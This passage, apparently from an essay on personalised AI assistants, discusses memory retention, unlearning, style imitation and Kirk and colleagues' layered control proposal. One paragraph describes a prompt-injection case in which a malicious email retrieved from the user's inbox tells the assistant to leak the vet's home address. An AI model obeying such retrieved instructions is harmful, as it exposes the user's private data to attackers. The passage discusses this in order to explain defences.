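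Other facts become harmful because they are stored after the reason for sharing them has passed. Suppose the vet mentions an illness to get help with a sick note, and months later the assistant brings it up while drafting a job application. Many memory systems make old entries less likely to be retrieved instead of deleting them, because a rarely used fact, such as an allergy, may turn out to be vital. This makes the illness less likely to appear in the job application, but it stays in storage, where a thief or an employee could find it. Deleting old entries protects against both problems but risks losing the allergy. Asking the vet how long to keep a sensitive fact would be a reasonable compromise.

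If an adapter has learned the fact, the safest remedy is probably to delete the adapter and train a new one without the email. This is feasible for one person's adapter, but it only works if the company has kept a record of the training data.

Retrieval is also risky because other people can write to the user's inbox. A malicious email might instruct the model, for example, to include the vet's home address in its next reply. If the assistant retrieves that email as background, it may obey. Developers can filter retrieved texts and instruct the model to treat them only as information. Luo and colleagues describe how these defences and the memory designs work much more often than they measure how much protection users get.

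### Imitating someone without consent

Writers feel less ownership of text when they have a model imitate their style, but they chose to do so. Someone else could also have a model imitate them without their consent. Anyone who has received enough of the vet's emails could put them in a prompt and ask for another in the same style.

How convincing an imitation is depends on the person imitated and the reader. Fine-tuned imitations of novelists have won readers over, but most imitations of ordinary reviewers failed an automated authorship test. Those that failed might still fool a busy colleague, who is easier to deceive than a verification program. People can also impersonate others without a language model, as Jamie Starbuck did when he wrote emails as his murdered wife.

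Knowing a user's facts probably helps an impostor as much as copying their style does. An email that declines an invitation because the vet is teaching that week, and suggests asking Priya, would seem genuine even if its sentences were a little longer than hers. A leak from her assistant's memory could supply those details, so protecting stored facts also helps prevent impersonation.

Authorship verification is the most developed technical check. It generally caught GPT-4o's imitations in Zeng and Nini's tests, but it is of little use for short emails. It also can't detect consent, because a receptionist who drafts replies for a vet with her permission would produce the same kind of text as an impostor. For an important request, such as a change of bank details, phoning the vet is a better check than analysing her writing style.

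### Who sets the limits

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, argue that the benefits and risks of personalisation often come from the same feature. An assistant that understands a minority dialect or adapts to a disability can help people whom a standard model serves badly, but it has to collect more data about them, and they may have to do more work to correct it. Users may come to depend on an assistant that saves them time, and an empathetic assistant may encourage them to become attached to it and disclose personal information.

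These are mostly arguments by analogy with social media and recommendation systems, and later evidence supports some better than others. In the five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues, personalisation didn't increase closeness, though memory may have increased disclosure. The trial was too short to rule out attachment that develops over months.

Kirk and colleagues propose three levels of control, each limited by the one above it. The law forbids the worst uses, such as generating child abuse material or inciting genocide, whatever a user prefers. Within the law, each company decides what else to refuse, so companies might differ on whether to allow a model with extreme political views. Users control the rest, including reading level, style and what the assistant remembers.

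The proposal gives users considerable freedom without letting them remove every safeguard through personalisation. Its weak point is the middle level, where the company setting the limits may also profit when people use the assistant more or tell it more about themselves. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that profit can shape such rules. An outside body could check the rules by measuring changes in what users decide and disclose, which their ratings do not always show.

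Imitation is also hard to place in the scheme. Kirk and colleagues leave style to the user because it creates few risks for others, which is true when the vet asks for shorter answers but not when someone else asks for an email in her style. Both requests concern only style, so a rule would have to depend on whose writing the samples are and whether that person agreed, neither of which is visible in the model's output.
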